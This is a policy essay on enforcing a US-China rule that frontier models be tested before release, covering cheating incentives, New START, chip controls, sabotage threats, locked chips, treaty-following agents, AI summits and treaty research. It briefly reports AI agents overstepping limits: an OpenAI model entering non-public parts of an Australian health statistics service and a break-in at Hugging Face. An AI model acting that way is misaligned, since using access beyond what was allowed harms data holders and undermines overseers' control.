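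History gives some reason to doubt that a country with a lead in AI could impose its terms on its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It gained much influence, but it didn't use the bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and spies helped the Soviets catch up. The gap between American and Chinese AI models is shorter, perhaps six to nine months. To turn a better model into a decisive military advantage, a government would still have to build and test weapons, and find its rival's nuclear submarines.

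One untested training run would therefore most likely bring only a temporary lead. But whether an agreement holds depends on what the governments believe. With a three-period delay, a government that put its chance of a permanent victory at one in three would cheat, and a government that thought its rival held this belief would have good reason not to sign.

### Whether governments would carry out their threats

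Punishment usually hurts the country that imposes it. When the United States won the Airbus case, the EU's trade commissioner warned that a tariff war would damage businesses and citizens on both sides. Small countries face an even harder choice. Antigua won a WTO case over American restrictions on online gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of obligations to protect American intellectual property. Hathaway and Shapiro recount that Antigua had not done so by 2011. The United States supplied 58% of Antigua's imports and provided regional security.

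Hathaway and Shapiro suggest that if punishment is too great a burden on the countries imposing it, an agreement can make it compulsory for all of them. If a country might use punishment as an excuse to break the rules, they suggest that the agreement can require a neutral ruling first and keep the penalty in proportion to the harm.

The testing rule would have both problems. Some American developers might welcome news that China had cheated, since they could then start their own untested runs. But if the rule was meant to stop any model from escaping control, those runs would add to the danger. Hathaway and Shapiro make a similar point about human rights treaties, where governments can't sensibly answer torture with torture. Stopping chip sales to China would be safer, but American companies would lose money and lobby against it. A quick ruling by a panel both governments had chosen in advance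 could at least help with the false accusations.

Both governments would also want to end a punishment early. In the repeated game, they get 1 each while they race and could get 3 each by cooperating again. If a cheater expects them to resume cooperation quickly, the threat to race deters much less. With the original payoffs and *δ* at 0.9, it takes at least five periods of racing to make a breach unprofitable if it stays hidden for three periods, and at least 21 if it stays hidden for six. Few governments would keep up a punishment that long when it also hurts them.

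A better design might let the injured country gain from the punishment. The violator would pause its large training runs for a while, while the injured country carried on without waiting for tests. If the violator gets nothing during the pause and the injured country gets 5, three periods are enough after a short breach and nine after a long one. The violator would have reason to accept even nine periods, because the alternative is a permanent race. The injured country would have no reason to end the pause early. It would still have to check that the violator had really stopped, and a proud government might refuse the humiliation even if accepting it would leave the country better off.

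### How New START ended

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits.

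The United States responded in kind, withholding data and notifications that the treaty required. This didn't bring Russia back, probably because the quarrel was about Ukraine. But neither country rushed to expand its arsenal. American officials judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but not by enough to matter much. Each side could still watch the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and a few dozen extra warheads would add little for a country that already has 1,550. Under an AI agreement, violations might be harder to detect, and small ones might matter more.

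New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021. Russia offered to keep the main limits for longer, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026).

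China has little reason to accept the nuclear limits the United States wants. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits, and China had broken off its last nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An agreement on AI would be vulnerable to the same disputes.

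In theory, a fixed end date can unravel an agreement. If both governments know which period is the last, neither can punish cheating in that period, so both will cheat. That leaves them no reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Real governments evidently don't reason so strictly, since New START's limits mostly held to the end. A short AI agreement would be easier to negotiate, but it would still need a serious prospect of renewal to give governments a reason to comply in its last year.

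### Cutting off chips

Advanced chips are the most obvious benefit that the United States could withdraw from China, but it already restricts sales of its best ones. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the same difficulty with Burma in 2011, which was so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to deny it. The United States would have to relax its chip controls as part of the agreement and then threaten to restore them. American officials who think the controls work would see this as giving up an effective policy to gain a way to punish violations.

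Cutting off chip sales would also take effect slowly. If China had already bought two million chips under the agreement, it could keep using them for years. A ban on new sales would do little to stop a training run due to finish in two months. It would matter more to a government planning several years ahead, though that government might prefer to rely on Huawei from the start.

China could not punish the United States in the same way, since American developers don't depend on Chinese AI chips, but it could restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced broad controls on these exports in October 2025, and about three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce in their trade dispute. An agreement on AI could pair this threat with the American threat to withhold chips, so that each side had something to lose. The risk is that either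 government would then cut off exports in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, and the AI agreement would collapse too.

### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States and China would each threaten to disrupt any AI project that risked upsetting the balance of power. They could begin by covertly damaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could always retaliate.

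MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that for the proposal to deter, the threat needs a clear line that the other side can't avoid crossing and that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one such line. MIRI replies that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and a government that waited until it was sure might have very little time left. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals may not be able to observe each other's progress well enough.

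MIRI also thinks sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training and could return to one saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about AI, players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed the projects.

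This objection is strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence forever, but weaker if the aim is to enforce something like the testing rule. In that case a delay might be punishment enough, because a developer that skipped a three-month wait and then lost three months to sabotage would have gained nothing.

The other objections apply to any use of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but little enough for a rival government to get in. It also questions whether leaders would order such attacks, since most past sabotage happened in wartime. A bluff would not deter anyone, and bombing a data centre could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that danger but notes that an unrestrained race also makes war more likely. It predicts that any such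 deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to carry out.

A threat of sabotage would also make inspections harder to agree on, because China would be reluctant to show American inspectors where its chips were if the United States might use that information to choose targets. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see and attack. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also forbid a great deal of harmless work.

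### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Governments wouldn't have to punish breaches of an agreement if AI chips prevented them. This is the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the subject of Aarne and Petrie's report. Each chip would have a small security processor beside it, inside a sealed case that disabled the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could just report what the chip had done, or it could block forbidden work.

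Under the testing rule, a developer would submit its planned run to the chips with a digital certificate from an approved evaluator. The chips would check the certificate and the size of the run, and would not start without a valid certificate. Neither government could change the rule alone, because the chips would accept new instructions only if both governments had signed them.

Both sides would also have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two to each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand and someone had added 1,000 altered ones, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

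Locked chips can leave a country bound by an agreement that its rival has broken. If Chinese engineers secretly found a flaw that let them unlock their own chips, the United States might discover the cheating at once and still be unable to respond, because its own chips would still be locked. In the repeated game, this makes *L* longer and a permanent victory more likely. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable, since a country that was cheated could stop complying immediately. But such an agreement could also collapse into a race overnight.

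A compromise would be to require a new licence for each chip every few months. Governments could then disable missing chips, which would otherwise keep working after a cut-off, by refusing to renew their licences. But if either government could withhold licences for both countries' chips, it could shut down much of the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. If each licensed only its own chips, neither could stop the other from cheating by withholding licences.

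The design also wouldn't affect the millions of existing chips without such a processor, or prevent a dangerous run that better algorithms had brought below the limit. It doesn't yet exist in a form that rival governments could trust, so for the next few years locked chips will be more a subject of research than a means of enforcing agreements.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the restraint into software instead of chips. The software would consist of AI agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instructions. These agents would obey the government using them unless an order would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent managing a government data centre would refuse to begin a large training run until it had seen the evaluator's report.

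This would make cheating harder. As AI does more of the work in armies and ministries, a government that wanted to break an agreement would need its AI agents to help, just as a president who defies a court needs officials to go along. It could also reduce inspections. If American officials could confirm that China's agents were the approved ones, they might not need to read every instruction those agents received.

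Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. China could run approved agents in the data centres it declared and different ones elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips. Any government that holds an agent's weights might also retrain it to ignore the treaty. The proposal therefore seems more useful against careless or low-level violations than against a head of state's decision to break the treaty.

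The agents would also need to understand the treaty. Diplomats often leave wording vague because they can't agree, and an American agent and a Chinese one might interpret "much stronger" differently. The article considers using the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and special tribunals to settle such disputes. It focuses on agents that governments use and leaves the private companies that train frontier models for later. Those companies can't yet guarantee that their agents will respect much simpler limits, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

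## What declarations without legal force achieve

Governments have never agreed on a limit on frontier AI, so they have never had to enforce one against each other. Since 2023 they have mostly signed declarations. If the United States and China adopted the testing rule tomorrow, it would probably be a declaration too, perhaps a page in which both presidents said that developers should wait for outside tests.

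### Why governments choose them

The political scientist Charles Lipson found in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments leave many important bargains out of treaties because they want to act quickly, avoid visible pledges, skip ratification or keep the option of changing the terms later.

The Cuban missile crisis shows the value of speed and secrecy. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba and kept the exchange secret. When the ambassador brought a letter recording the deal, Kennedy gave it back. The last American missiles left Turkey the following April. A treaty would have taken far too long and would have required telling both the Senate and Turkey.

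An informal promise can also replace a treaty that was never ratified. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Each government said it would stay within the treaty's limits if the other did. Both largely did so until late 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them.

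Abbott and Snidal use the term "sovereignty costs" for the authority a government can give up, by joining a treaty, over a subject it cares about. These costs are highest in matters of security. A president might sign a statement that developers should be careful while refusing to let an international body decide when an American developer may start training.

Declarations are also open to more participants. Only states and international organisations can normally join a treaty, but a company can sign a voluntary commitment alongside governments. This matters for AI because companies own the models.

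### Why they often change little

The features that make a declaration easy to sign also make a signature weaker evidence that a country intends to comply. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China intends to make its developers wait for tests. If China would sign a declaration 90% of the time when it meant to comply and 80% of the time when it didn't, its signature should raise their confidence only to 53%. Now suppose a treaty required China to admit inspectors, and China would accept it 60% of the time if it meant to comply but only 20% of the time if it didn't. Acceptance should then raise their confidence from 50% to 75%.

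A text that everyone must approve can also be no more demanding than the least willing signatory will accept. If each government's limit on how strict a text it will sign fell at random between 0 and 100, the lowest limit would average 33 among two governments, about 3 among 29, and about 1 among 90. Real governments' positions aren't random. A host can also leave out the most reluctant governments, but it then has to explain why an important country is missing.

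Even a government that wants to comply with a declaration may not know how. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" includes no specific action for officials to take or journalists to check. If the declaration also provides for no inspectors or penalties, the only consequence of a breach is whatever embarrassment others can create. When the United States openly exceeded the SALT II limits, the Soviet Union could do little except protest and build more weapons itself.

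A precise declaration with published test results would avoid some of these weaknesses, but a government that refuses a treaty because it dislikes being constrained will probably dislike such a declaration too.

### Four AI summits

The series of AI summits that Britain started in 2023 is a fair test of what non-binding declarations achieve, because the same governments attended each one and anyone can compare the texts.

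| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia, which Britain did not invite | Study the risks of frontier AI together | An international scientific report, now in its second edition |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, which attended the ministers' session | Link national safety institutes; propose shared thresholds for severe risks | A network of institutes, but no shared thresholds |
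| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | A foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million to start |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and Britain | No leading AI power | Widen access to AI and share tools, all voluntarily | Little that an outsider could check |

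The Bletchley summit probably achieved the most. Governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of those companies hadn't given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access. By the end of 2024, though, the British and American institutes had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

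It is hard to know how much of this the declaration caused. Months before the summit, Britain had already set up the team that became its institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to want government testers, who can use classified knowledge about weapons. The summit did at least give the companies and the institute a public promise to cite.

The ministers in Seoul made a more ambitious promise to work on shared thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without further safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The testing rule also needs a shared threshold. The Paris statement contained none, and no government faced any consequences for that.

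Britain said it refused to sign in Paris partly because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. Britain therefore found the text too weak, while the United States disliked its whole direction, and no single redraft would have satisfied both.

A year later both governments signed the declaration in New Delhi. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could sign despite this position because the declaration committed it to very little.

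As the number of signatories grew from Bletchley to New Delhi, the texts covered dangerous models less. This fits the argument that the least willing signatory limits what a text can include, but the hosts' priorities could also explain it. France wanted a summit that attracted investment, and India wanted one about poorer countries' access to AI. Both would probably have shifted the focus away from dangerous models even with fewer countries attending.

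### Whether companies kept their Seoul commitments

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

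In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the twenty signatories. Zhipu AI and the French developer Mistral were not among the twelve.

Counting the published frameworks overstates the effect of the commitments, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the Seoul summit began. At most nine companies wrote one because of their promise, and some of those nine may have been planning to anyway. Still, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia probably would not all have published within the same few weeks without a deadline.

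A published framework can also be poor. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the level of AI capability at which they would pause development.

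The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and many of their criteria are stricter than anything in the Seoul text, so these scores don't mean that the companies broke 65% or more of their promises. But the missing pause thresholds do matter under the Seoul commitments, because a promise to stop when risks become intolerable has little content until the company defines that point.

The closest study of conduct concerns a different set of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only slightly above half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The researchers gave credit only for what companies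 had disclosed, so the results are better evidence of how little outsiders can see than of how companies behave. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how an alleged breach of a voluntary commitment can go unresolved. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first safety document on it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline, and no body was responsible for ruling on the accusation, so the dispute went no further. An explicit requirement for a test report before release would have settled the question.

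### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* pointed out that Biden's government had adopted this policy in a security memo the month before, whereas China had resisted declaring it publicly. The United States therefore gave up nothing. China may not have changed its plans either, and no foreigner can inspect its nuclear command system to find out. But a Chinese general who wanted to automate a launch would now have to propose something Xi had publicly ruled out.

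Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva that May to talk about AI, but no second meeting followed before Biden left office. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives the two governments a regular occasion to discuss AI, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

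Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The White House published a list of outcomes late that night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The two lists, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word on two points: the governments would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, and they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

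The American and Chinese texts have small differences that lawyers would have spent days removing from a treaty. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council promised it "in" November. China's foreign ministry also said in a one-page statement that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the statement as light on details.

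Neither list defined an incident. Berkowitz observed at the time that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

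OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have seen a minor accident that a company could handle alone, while Chinese officials might have seen an American cyberattack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

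A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, and China declined. If an agreement obliged each side to answer within an hour, failing to answer would at least be a breach.

The American government has described more ambitious plans than the Chinese one. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be a useful first step towards the testing rule, since neither country can rely on the other's tests without knowing how they work. But China didn't mention testing in its public summary, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add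 guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his description of it varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

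These would be very different rules. If a general orders an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, the drone would break the first rule but probably not the last, because a human launched the operation. An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would also break the first rule, and no navy would give up such a system. The last rule would forbid hardly anything that either army is known to want.

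The Chinese account of the same meeting is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua reported this as Xi's own remark rather than something the two presidents had agreed, and mentioned neither military decisions nor a session of the AI dialogue due that month.

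The omission doesn't prove that Bessent exaggerated, since China may have preferred to keep a sensitive subject out of a short press report. But the United States would have little to quote if it later accused China of breaking its word. By contrast, after Lima, China had at least accepted the nuclear principle in public.

All four understandings are more likely to help by preventing a mistake than by restraining anyone. A government can want an incident channel even while competing as hard as it can. EconoTimes quotes no official who expects more, and reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

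### The United Nations

China wants the UN, rather than its dialogue with Washington, to be the main forum for AI. A foreign ministry spokesman stated this preference for the UN in September when asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others can discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body may address military AI.

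Governments created the bodies by consensus, but when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can work without American approval, but it would have trouble studying frontier models if American developers declined to help.

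A scientific panel could still make later agreements easier. The climate panel the UN founded in 1988 has no power over any government, but negotiators have relied on its reports ever since. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that an AI panel would help most by narrowing down where the danger starts. Bengio's report already covers many of the same topics, so the main advantage of the UN's AI panel is that more countries chose it.

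Military AI has a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add rules on particular weapons. In November 2013, its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks began in 2014, and the parties agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles confirm, for example, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but they do not prohibit any weapons.

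The pace is slow partly because the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution could call for more talks but not oblige any country to accept their result.

After 13 years of discussion, the parties in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The parties did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

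Leaving legal force until last lets negotiators argue about what the rules should forbid before anyone has to refuse a treaty on principle. But it also lets governments that oppose binding rules use their veto twice, first to weaken the text and later to keep it voluntary. Armies will also have bought two more years' worth of weapons by then, and will be less willing to give them up.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum, as opponents of landmines did. When the same convention produced only weak rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and more than 120 signed a complete ban within about fourteen months. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage others from using them but would leave out the countries with the most advanced ones.

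### Whether soft commitments grow into hard ones

Defenders of declarations often call them a first step. Governments get used to working together, agree on definitions and find that complying is easier than they feared. A treaty can then make the existing practice compulsory.

The rules on reporting nuclear accidents began as voluntary guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in January 1985. They covered which accidents a country should report to its neighbours and what information it should give. Fifteen months later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government said nothing until 28 April, two days after the explosion, and after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had drafted and adopted a binding convention on early notification, based on the guidelines. It entered into force a month later.

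The guidelines did not make the Soviet Union report Chernobyl, but they meant negotiators had a text ready when the disaster made governments want one. The new duty was also easy for governments to accept, since it required a country to report an accident but not to close a reactor. Even so, the convention doesn't oblige governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

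Many rich countries wanted a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992. Malaysia and other developing countries objected that it would restrict how they used their own land, so the summit produced a statement of principles with the words "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2007, after fifteen more years of meetings, the General Assembly adopted another forest text with the same words in its title. By then governments understood each other's positions, but they still disagreed about who should bear the cost of leaving trees standing, and more declarations would not settle that.

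Two cases can't establish how often declarations become binding, and the successes are easier to remember. Stalled declarations may also have done some harm if they let governments claim to be dealing with a problem. But the contrast between the two cases suggests which AI commitments are more likely to become binding. A duty to report serious AI incidents resembles the nuclear convention, because it would burden governments little and a bad enough accident would make it popular. American and Chinese officials could define an incident now, in a voluntary text, so that the definition is ready if such an accident happens. The testing rule is closer to the forest treaty, because it would slow each country in a race, and the two disagree about who would lose more.

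Some of the commitments companies made in Seoul have already become firmer obligations without a treaty. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice asks developers that sign it for a similar document. The Seoul summit only partly explains this, since a California senator had introduced a bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit. The governor vetoed that version. By the time legislators tried again, most of the companies they wanted to regulate had already written a framework, which made it hard to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. China has no equivalent of the California law, so Zhipu AI's Seoul promise to publish a framework remains voluntary.

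## What makes agreements change what states do

When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, it had already passed the law it planned to use to implement it. Suppose a researcher later finds that parties to the convention regulate AI more strictly than other countries do. The convention might have caused none of the difference, because the governments most willing to regulate AI are also the most likely to join. This selection problem affects almost all the evidence on whether agreements work.

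Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares measuring a treaty's effect to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it. Sick people would take the drug and healthy people wouldn't, so even a good drug might seem to make people ill. Medical researchers avoid this by choosing at random which patients get the drug. Nobody can assign treaties to governments at random, so researchers have to estimate what a country that signed would have done if it hadn't.

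### Honest mistakes and shallow promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments keep most of their agreements and seldom break them on purpose. They traced most breaches to unclear wording, governments' lack of money or staff, and the time needed for large social and economic changes. On this view, clearer rules, better reporting and technical help would improve compliance more than sanctions would. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs describes this "managerial school" as treating formal enforcement as almost irrelevant.

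The testing rule could easily produce breaches of this kind, which sanctions would not fix. A developer might expect a modest improvement from a training run and get a much stronger model, while its government sincerely believed the rule did not cover the run. A regulator with ten evaluators might approve reports it had no time to check.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments generally complied with agreements and did so with little enforcement, but they objected to the conclusion that enforcement was therefore unimportant. Governments mostly sign shallow agreements, which need little enforcement because governments gain little by cheating. If the testing rule imposed a three-day wait, both governments would probably comply without any threat, but that would be poor evidence of whether they would comply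 with a six-month wait.

Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) studies international rules on oil pollution by tankers. From the 1950s, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Captains often ignored the limits because hardly anyone could catch them. In the 1970s, governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks on new large tankers, so that ships would produce less oily water to dump. The tanks were expensive, but almost every owner fitted them. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had them, and the port's government could detain a ship that didn't.

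The managerial school can cite the rule's better design, and Downs and his co-authors can cite the threat of detention, but the design and the threat each seem unlikely to have worked alone. The tanker case is also a reason to prefer AI rules about equipment, such as chips, to rules about conduct, such as which experiments a laboratory may run.

### Two answers from the same data

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as an importer's payment to a supplier abroad. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to impose such restrictions.

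Beth Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997 to see whether accepting the IMF's Article VIII, a commitment not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions, changed what they did. Countries restricted payments in 26% of the years when they had accepted the article, compared with 76% of the years when they had not. Much of this gap has other causes, so Simmons adjusted for factors such as growth, trade and the use of IMF loans. She still found that countries that had accepted were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. She argued that governments comply to protect their reputations, because breaking a public legal promise damages the market confidence they wanted to gain.

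Von Stein used the same data and found that, among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they accepted it. The IMF usually urges members to accept only after they have removed most of their restrictions, so countries tended to comply before accepting.

Von Stein's statistical model has separate equations for whether a country accepts the article, how it behaves if it accepts, and how it behaves if it doesn't. The model allows factors that can't be measured directly, such as a finance minister's belief in free markets, to influence both the decision to accept and the later behaviour. She found a strong link between the two. After correcting for it, she estimated that the commitment made a country 13% less likely to restore restrictions in the first year after it had lifted them. She found virtually no effect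 from the second year, when the ordinary method showed a 23% effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select states already willing to comply and constrain them, so evidence of selection doesn't rule out an effect. They also argued that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions about the unmeasured factors. They matched countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that hadn't, and got results close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching can only account for factors researchers have measured, which don't include the finance minister's beliefs. The data can't settle the dispute, though both sides' results imply that most of the raw 50-percentage-point gap came from something other than the legal promise.

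An agreement that only selects states already willing to comply could still be useful for AI. If American officials learned from China's signature that it really meant to make developers wait, they wouldn't much care whether the treaty had caused that intention. But the IMF could select well because it looked at what countries had already done. Negotiators could do the same by requiring each government to publish test reports and declare its chips for a year before the testing rule took effect. Selection reveals a government's intentions only when it joins, so an agreement that only selected would give the other side no protection if a new president or a sudden breakthrough changed those intentions.

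### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first review of all the quantitative research they could find on whether treaties work. They found 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Their title gave the answer: *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Asked whether treaties work, Poirier replied "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

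*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results, unlike complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better.

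These results don't measure how much treaties change behaviour. To combine studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A treaty that cut child labour by 2 percentage points, give or take 0.5, would have a Z-statistic of 4, while one that cut it by 20 points, give or take 10, would have a Z-statistic of only 2. A high score therefore means that researchers are confident there was an effect, but the effect may be small.

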